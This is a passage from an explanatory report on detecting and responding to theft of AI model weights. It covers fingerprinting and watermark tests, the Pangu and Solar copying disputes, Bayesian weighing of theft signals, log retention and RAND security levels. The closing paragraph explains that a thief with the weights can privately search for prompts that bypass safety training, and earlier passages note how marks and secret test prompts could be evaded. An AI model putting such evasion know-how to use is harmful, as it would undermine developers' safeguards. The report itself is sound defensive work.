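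The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often it misses a true ancestor, but not how many innocent models it may name. Qiu and colleagues propose that a company wanting to show it copied nobody could use the test's p-value as a score. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a candidate this close if none were related. The score averaged above 0.85 when the candidate list contained no ancestor and near zero when it did. But a company accused of copying a model could get a high score by leaving that model off the list, so the accuser should have a say in which models are included.

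### Prompts chosen to separate the models

Many random prompts are uninformative because any model might give the same answer. Hu and colleagues instead search for prompts on which the base model gives two particular words almost equal probability, with one slightly ahead. An unrelated model could easily rank the other word higher, while a model made from the base will tend to keep the same order. They use about 300 such prompts and count how often the suspect model ranks the two words the same way as the base model. If an unrelated model's rankings were random, it would agree on about 150 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 9, so 200 agreements would be nearly six standard deviations above chance.

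Hu and colleagues measure how often some unrelated models agree with the base model and use that to set the threshold for calling a suspect derived, because unrelated models may not behave randomly. They tested five base models against 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised variants. With prompts alone, they recognised 87% to 96% of each base's fine-tuned variants and 81% to 98% of its quantised ones, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. When they also used each token's probability, they recognised 88% to 97%, and wrongly flagged at most 0.6%.

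Two older methods did much worse on variants of Meta's Llama 3. TRAP wrongly flagged 50% of the unrelated fine-tuned models and 59% of the unrelated quantised ones, while LLMmap wrongly flagged 8% and 56%.

Later training had damaged many of the variants that Hu and colleagues missed. For instance, the missed variants of one Mistral model had scores about 20% lower on average on three general tests of ability. A thief has little use for weights damaged that badly, so these failures may matter less than one would think from their number.

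Finding the 300 prompts took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. Checking a suspect model by prompts alone took about 28 minutes and 30,000 requests, or 100 tries per prompt, and a rival might limit or notice that many requests. The developer should keep the prompts secret, because a rival that knows them could prepare for the test.

All these experiments used fairly small models. Hu and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters, and most of the other tests stopped at 14 billion or less. Nobody has published comparable error rates for the largest commercial models. Good controls for those models would also be hard to find, because few models have similar ability and some were trained on each other's answers. A rival model distilled from the base may match it more often than the controls do without containing any of its weights, and a black-box test can't reliably distinguish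 distillation from reuse of the weights.

### Marks that the owner implants

An implanted mark avoids the need for controls, because the owner decides in advance what it will look for.

Suppose a developer gives a model to 20 customers. For each customer, it draws a secret list of a million plus and minus signs and uses them to move a million weights up or down by 1% of their typical size. The model should behave almost exactly as before. If a copy turns up online, the developer subtracts the original weights from the copy's and compares the differences with the 20 lists. For an exact copy, the differences have a correlation of 1 with the list of the customer it came from and about 0, give or take 0.001, with the others.

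The mark can survive changes much larger than itself. The 4-bit rounding described above adds errors about nine times the size of the mark, so the correlation with the right list falls to about 0.11. That is still over 100 times what chance would produce, and none of the other 19 lists would have nearly as high a correlation. This calculation assumes that the rounding errors are unrelated to the list and that the developer can restore the order of the weights if somebody has changed it.

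A developer that can only send prompts to a suspect model can't check its weights for a mark. It can instead plant invented answers to a few secret questions in its own model, as described earlier, and see whether the suspect model gives them. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each question, the chance that it gives at least three of ten expected answers is about 1 in 8 million. The questions lose much of their value once the developer has shown them in court or sent them to a service that keeps logs, so it should prepare several sets and use one at a time.

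Training a model to carry marks can slightly worsen it. A mark also can't identify a copy stolen before the developer added it. Someone who suspects that a model carries a mark may be able to weaken it with enough effort, so failing to find one doesn't clear a suspect model.

The developer also has to prove that it chose the mark before the leak, because anybody who searches a model long enough will find something odd to call a mark. It can leave the lists and questions, sealed, with a lawyer when it sends out each copy. Natural fingerprints need similar protection. The SELF paper warns that an accuser who can freely choose the test inputs can make unrelated models look alike, so both sides should agree on the inputs, the controls and the limit before anyone tests the suspect.

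### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In early July 2025, just after Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch but had continued training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group based this conclusion on a reported correlation of 0.927 between the two models.

The 0.927 is the correlation between two curves, one for Pangu Pro MoE and one for Qwen2.5-14B. Each curve shows how widely the model's attention weights are spread in each layer, from the first to the last. The analysts couldn't compare the weights one to one because Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-14B has about 14 billion.

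Such a curve reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, and if the 48 numbers were independent, the correlation between two unrelated models would typically differ from zero by about 0.15, compared with 0.001 for a million entries. They aren't independent, because neighbouring layers tend to be alike and the curves of many models rise or fall in similar places. If a curve holds only as much information as eight independent numbers, the typical difference is nearly 0.4, and a score of 0.927 would be unusual but not extraordinary. Critics on GitHub reported that the same method gave scores above 0.8 for other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying.

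Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim within days. It said it hadn't made the model by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Some of the published code contained Alibaba's copyright notices, which are evidence that Huawei reused code, as the licence allowed, but not that it reused weights. Somebody who claimed to work on the Pangu team then posted an anonymous letter accusing the lab of repackaging other companies' models. The author's identity and account remain unconfirmed. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment.

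The analysis therefore gave a reason to look further, but it didn't settle whether Huawei had used Qwen's weights. Qiu and colleagues still cite it among the reports that question whether supposedly independent models are in fact independent. An independent examiner could have learned more by including a dozen unrelated models as controls and asking Huawei for saved versions of Pangu from early in its training.

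### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

An accusation in South Korea ended more clearly because the accused company, Upstage, could produce such records. It had developed Solar Open 100B under a government programme for Korean companies to train large models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another Korean startup, Sionic AI, claimed that Solar derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. His main evidence was the very high cosine similarity between the weights of the two models' normalisation layers. He also pointed to a Zhipu copyright notice in Solar's code.

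Normalisation layers scale the numbers that pass through a model, and their weights are usually all positive. Cosine similarity, unlike correlation, doesn't subtract the average first, so two lists of positive numbers will score as similar whatever their origin. For example, two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99, and a correlation of around 0, give or take 0.016.

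A similarity of 0.99 between two matrices of a million ordinary weights would be conclusive evidence of derivation, but unrelated models can be expected to score that high on normalisation weights. Other engineers who repeated the comparison with a third company's model also found high similarities. Normalisation weights make up only about 0.0004% of Solar's parameters, so even a real match there would have left the origin of nearly all of the model unexplained.

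Upstage invited critics to a public session in Seoul on 2 January and showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model. If genuine, these are strong evidence, because a model trained from scratch starts out producing nonsense and improves gradually, whereas one built on GLM's weights would have been competent from the start. Ko apologised within days.

Upstage could answer in a day because it had kept those versions. A developer that trains its own models should also keep its versions and deposit dated hashes of them outside the company, in case somebody accuses it. Before accusing anyone else, it should run its test on several models it knows are unrelated. Ko's measure would have failed that check if he had run it before publishing.

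## Deciding whether a theft happened and how late it was found

Upstage's own records ended the dispute over its model, but a developer that suspects a theft rarely has one record or test that settles the matter. More often it has a vague warning, an odd log entry or a rival's similar model, and has to decide how much weight to give that evidence and what to do in the meantime.

### Combining two signals

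Suppose the security team thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody has copied the model's weights this year. Nobody publishes theft rates for AI developers, so the 2% must be a judgement about who wants the weights and how well the company protects them. Then a government agency warns that an intruder may have been in the network. The team estimates that such a warning would arrive in 40% of years with a theft and 10% of years without one, so the warning is four times as likely if there was a theft.

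The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance of a theft divided by the chance of no theft. A 2% chance means odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The warning multiplies them by 4, giving 0.0816. Dividing 0.0816 by 1.0816 turns the odds back into a chance of about 7.5%, so there has probably still been no theft.

A week later, a reporter asks about a folder name that exists only on the server holding the weights. The team thinks such a question is 20 times more likely if a theft happened (20%) than if it didn't (1%). That raises the odds of a theft to 1.63, a probability of about 62%, if the reporter's source is independent of the agency's.

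The team then searches its logs and finds no sign of copying. This is more reassuring the further back the logs go. Suppose a search finds the copying nine times out of ten if the logs cover the day it happened. With a full year of logs, the search would miss the copying 10% of the time, and the chance that a theft happened falls to 14%. With logs for only the last 90 days, about a quarter of the year, the search would miss it 78% of the time, and the chance falls only to 56%.

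| Evidence | How much likelier after a theft | Odds | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.020 | 2% |
| Agency's warning | 4 times | 0.082 | 7.5% |
| Reporter's question | 20 times | 1.63 | 62% |
| Then either: nothing in a year of logs | 0.1 times | 0.16 | 14% |
| Or: nothing in 90 days of logs | 0.78 times | 1.27 | 56% |

### Shared sources and guessed numbers

The chance rises from 7.5% to 62% only if the two signals are independent. If the reporter heard the folder name from somebody who had seen the agency's file, the reporter's question adds no evidence and the chance stays at 7.5%. Homeland Security and the FBI could warn the same company about the same intrusion without realizing they were both doing so, and several news reports about Fireworks may have relied on one bulletin.

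Even a small chance of a shared source makes the reporter's question much weaker evidence of a theft. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reporter is repeating the agency's information, in which case the question would come 90% of the time whether or not there was a theft. The question is then only 2.7 times as likely after a theft as without one, instead of 20 times, and the chance of a theft is 18%. The effect is so large because an independent question is assumed to come only 1% of the time without a theft, so even a few repeats would make up most of the questions that come when there was none.

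The team should therefore ask each informant when and how they learned what they know. If one informant knows a detail that another couldn't have known, that is good evidence that their sources differ. It is also safer to combine signals of different kinds, such as a warning about network traffic and a file whose hash matches the developer's register.

When a team searches its logs after a warning, it can also find what looks like a second sign of theft, such as a login at three in the morning. If the same search would have found such a login in any other week, the login is about as likely without a theft as with one, and it shouldn't change the estimated probability of theft.

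The numbers are guesses too. If each signal is half as strong as the team thought, the final probability of theft is 29%, and if each is twice as strong, it is 87%. A starting probability of 0.5% instead of 2% gives 29%, and one of 5% gives 81%. The team can say only that a theft is somewhere between fairly unlikely and very likely. That is still useful, because some precautions make sense at either end of the range.

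Guesses get worse under pressure, so the developer should write down its estimates for the common signals before any arrive. It should also record every tip and alarm and how each turned out. A developer that has had eleven anonymous tips in three years, all groundless, can roughly estimate how often such tips come when no theft has happened.

### Why a late signal is hard to check

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Google's investigators had been responding to since March 2025 and linked to suspected Chinese groups. The victims included technology companies and law firms. The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average, mainly because they put the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines, which don't run ordinary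 security software.

In many of these cases the victim had deleted the logs from the break-in, so the investigators couldn't establish how the intruder got in. When a company keeps logs for 90 days and finds an intrusion after 393, the logs from the first 303 days are gone. If the intruder copied the weights on a random day of the intrusion, there is a 23% chance that the logs still cover that day.

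The copying can be quick. Yoder and colleagues print the log of an intruder who cloned a server that holds a company's login data. He started the clone at 03:37, had it by 03:42 and deleted it at 04:05. All of this takes up five lines of the log, and without them the company would find no evidence on the original server. In several other cases, intruders logged in to the victim's code store with valid credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files.

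Some intruders also removed the backdoor when they had finished, and the investigators found it only in old backup images. One intruder installed a new copy after the victim had begun its investigation, and set it to stay silent until a date months away. A developer that searches once, finds nothing and goes back to deleting its logs could miss such a program. Another victim's experience doesn't help much with the search either, because Google's investigators never saw the group use the same control address for two victims.

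A developer can check an outside signal against its logs only if it keeps the logs for longer than the detection lag. It also needs some margin, because automatic deletion continues until somebody stops it. If a warning arrives 80 days after the copying and logs are kept for 90 days, the developer has ten days to stop the relevant logs from being deleted.

Mandiant also points out that a company whose logs are too short to show what an intruder took may have to assume and disclose the worst case. An AI developer, for example, might have to treat its weights as stolen because an intruder reached the server that holds them and no record shows what the intruder did there.

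### How late the known thefts came to light

The table lists the lag from the copying to the first sign of it. The last column applies the retention rule.

| Case | First sign | Lag | Would 90 days of logs cover the copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs, 2025 | Decoy key | Minutes | Yes |
| Mistral's code, 2026 | Sale listing, as far as is known | About a day | Yes |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Files online or its own staff | Days | Yes |
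| Apple (Zhang), 2018 | Resignation meeting | Days | Yes |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Files online | At most 7 days | Yes |
| Notion's chats, 2026 | Notice from Fireworks | 9 days | Yes |
| xAI (Li, alleged), 2025 | Review of security logs | About two and a half weeks | Yes |
| State Department email, 2023 | Customer's own alert | About a month | Yes |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Files online | Up to 4 months | Perhaps |
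| Apple (Chen, alleged), 2019 | Colleague's report | At most about 7 months | Perhaps |
| Waymo, 2016 | Staff leaving together | 6 to 9 months | No |
| Valeo, 2022 | Code on a shared screen | About a year | No |
| Google (Ding), 2023 | Tip about a presentation | 241 to 587 days | No |
| TSMC, 2025 | Monitoring | Weeks to about 2 years | Only the latest |
| NXP, 2020 | Another victim's investigation | Weeks to over 2 years | Only the latest |
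| Samsung, 2024 | Probably prosecutors | Over 7 years | No |

Ninety days would have been enough in only half of the 16 cases. The cases with short lags mostly involve thieves who wanted attention or money, or who gave themselves away almost at once, while the cases with long lags involve people who wanted to use the material quietly.

A year of logs would have given Google records back only to the end of December 2022, leaving out more than seven months of Ding's uploads.

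### Thefts that nobody has found

Like Mandiant's dwell times, the table leaves out thefts that nobody has found, so it makes thefts look quicker to find than they are.

If thefts take two years on average to be discovered, and a theft that is still secret has the same chance of coming to light each day, however old it is, then the share known *t* years after they happen is 1 − e^(−t/2). After one year, 39% are known. Someone who studied only those thefts would find an average lag of about five and a half months, less than a quarter of the true figure.

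The same assumption shows how many thefts a retention period would cover.

| Logs kept for | Share of thefts discovered while the log of the copying still exists |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 12% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 63% |
| 3 years | 78% |
| 5 years | 92% |

The two-year average is an illustration, and assuming a constant chance of discovery is probably too optimistic, because witnesses forget, staff leave, and an old model may never attract enough interest for anybody to notice a copy. If 30% of thefts never come to light, only about 28% would be known after a year.

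The 393-day BRICKSTORM average has the same bias because it includes only intrusions that somebody found. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported in September 2025 that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years. Some victims probably don't know yet that they were breached.

Hearing nothing for a year is therefore only mildly reassuring. Under these assumptions, if somebody stole the weights a year ago, there is a 61% chance that the developer would have heard nothing so far. Hearing nothing lowers a 2% estimate of the probability of such a theft to about 1.2%.

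### What to keep on rented machines

Mandiant advises companies to keep logs well beyond 90 days and to send those from network devices and hypervisors to central, long-term storage. It also recommends an alert for any log that stops unexpectedly, because an intruder may have switched it off. A developer that rents its machines can do only part of this itself.

| Record | Who holds it | What the developer can do |
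|---|---|---|
| Reads of the stored weights | The developer, if it switches the logging on | Copy the log at once to a separate account that no engineer can edit |
| Use of the keys that decrypt the weights | The developer or its key service | The same |
| Traffic leaving the machines | The developer for its virtual machines, the host for the physical network | Keep totals for each destination and day |
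| Cloning and copying of virtual disks | The host | Write into the contract how long the host keeps this log and how fast it must hand it over |
| Logins by the host's own staff | The host | The same |
| Backup images of the servers | Either | Keep one from each quarter and scan old ones when somebody publishes a new way of recognising malware |

The standard settings don't cover all of this. Amazon's event history, for example, covers administrative actions from the past 90 days. Customers have to turn on logging of reads from stored files and decide how long to keep those logs.

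The key log deserves special care because it partly makes up for the records that the developer can't see. If the developer encrypts its stored weights and holds the keys elsewhere, someone who clones the disk can't use the weights without the key, and using the key leaves an entry in the developer's own log. But a running model's weights are unencrypted in memory unless the hardware can shield them, and a host or intruder who copies that memory needs no key.

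Three years seems a reasonable time to keep logs of access to model weights. Logs of access to code and research documents should be kept longer, perhaps five years or more, because a stolen method stays useful longer than a stolen model.

Storage is not much of an obstacle to keeping logs for years. At 500 bytes each, Google's six million recorded uploads and downloads a day would take up about 3 gigabytes, or 3.3 terabytes over three years. That is less than two copies of a trillion-parameter model, and a log of access to the weights alone would be tiny. Privacy law may be a bigger obstacle, especially in Europe, where a company needs a good reason to keep records of its employees' activity for years. Long retention is easier to justify if it is limited to logs of access to the weights, keys and training code.

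### RAND on detection

RAND's 2024 study of protecting model weights, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts, defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the most important operations of the most capable states. Detection requirements rise with each level.

At level 1, the developer logs which account opened the weights and when. At level 2, it records every sensitive action in a system that allows new entries but no changes, and tracks copies of the weights on its network. Level 3, meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, adds people who check samples of the activity, software that looks for unusual traffic, and frequent compromise assessments, which are searches for an intruder who may already be inside. At level 4, the developer protects the logs in hardware and regularly tries to steal its own weights, which also shows whether anyone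 would notice a real theft.

At level 3, RAND includes decoy weights on a server that no employee uses, but says many experts think such traps don't work. It also cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking material, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

One of its suggestions would limit the harm from discovering a theft late. Researchers could run any code they liked on the server holding the weights, but the server would send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, copying a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would take about 143 years. A thief who went unnoticed for two years would have 7 gigabytes, or 1.4% of the model. Experts disagreed sharply about such limits, with some calling them very useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits also do nothing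 against somebody who copies the disk without going through the server.

The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the five levels to training methods. At level 3 it recommends software that blocks suspicious transfers and software that learns each person's normal behaviour and reports departures from it. At level 4 it adds canary traps, which are slightly different versions of a training recipe given to different people so that a leaked version can be traced to its source. People in sensitive posts also have to take holidays, because a stand-in may notice what the usual person was hiding.

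In 2024 RAND thought security level 5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for it, aimed at AI data centres.

### What developers have promised

RAND's study covers preventing and noticing theft, but not planning for the harm afterwards. Developers' own safety frameworks, which are public documents describing how a company will protect a model as it becomes more dangerous, don't go much further. In 2024 RAND found that these frameworks hadn't yet set out concrete security measures.

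Some companies have become more specific about protection. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, recommends particular RAND levels for models with particular abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example of a policy on what happens after a suspected theft. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised to have internal procedures for a security incident involving model weights and to practise them in exercises, but it did not specify when it would tell a government or the public. Companies revise these policies often, so anyone relying on such a promise should read the current text.

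The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, sets a firmer deadline. Signatories have five days to send a first report of a serious security breach involving their model, including the copying of its weights, so they can't wait for a complete investigation before deciding whom to tell.

### When to act

Acting on a signal can make sense even if the developer doesn't believe a theft happened. An action is worth taking if the chance of a theft, multiplied by the loss the action would prevent, is greater than the action's cost. The figures below are invented and assume that each action would prevent a $10 million loss if a theft had happened.

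| Action | Cost | Worth taking if the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|---|
| Stop deleting logs | $10,000 | 0.1% |
| Replace every key that opens the weights | $100,000 | 1% |
| Hire outside investigators | $500,000 | 5% |
| Cut off all research access to the weights until the search ends | $5 million | 50% |

In the earlier example, the agency's warning alone would justify the first three actions, at 7.5%. The reporter's question would justify the fourth.

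When a developer suspects a theft, speed matters more than certainty, because nobody can recall copied weights and an intruder may still be looking for them or be partway through a transfer that takes hours. The developer should preserve the evidence and search quietly, as after any outside warning. It should also replace the keys and call its FBI contact. RAND puts reporting even a suspected severe breach to law enforcement at level 2, among the basic measures. The developer shouldn't accuse an employee or a rival yet, since a false accusation would harm an innocent party and a correct one would give the guilty person time to destroy evidence.

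Once a theft is more likely than not, the developer should plan as if the thief has a working copy. It should move the remaining weights to machines it has rebuilt from scratch, tell its board, and work out what the model could do for someone who ignores every safeguard. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer shouldn't wait for proof, because the makers of the affected software need time to fix them and a government may need to warn others. The developer should also check whether the same intruder could have reached customers' data, and tell the customers if so.

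Missing logs shouldn't keep a case in the first stage. If an intruder had an account that could read the weights and no record shows whether he used it, further searching may never lower the estimated probability of theft, and the developer has to choose its precautions without knowing whether the weights were stolen.

A white-box match between the developer's weights and a file held by somebody with no right to it would prove a theft, as would logs of an unauthorised account reading all the weights and sending them out. The developer can then accuse, sue or ask websites to remove the files, with evidence it can show to a court. It should tell regulators and the public what was taken and what it still doesn't know.

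A theft also endangers the copy that the developer still sells, because somebody with the weights can test millions of prompts in private, find those that get past the model's safety training, and use them on the developer's own service. The developer may need stronger filters around the model, or may have to retire it early. The thief also has any passwords or private data that the model memorised in training, but the developer can still replace the passwords.
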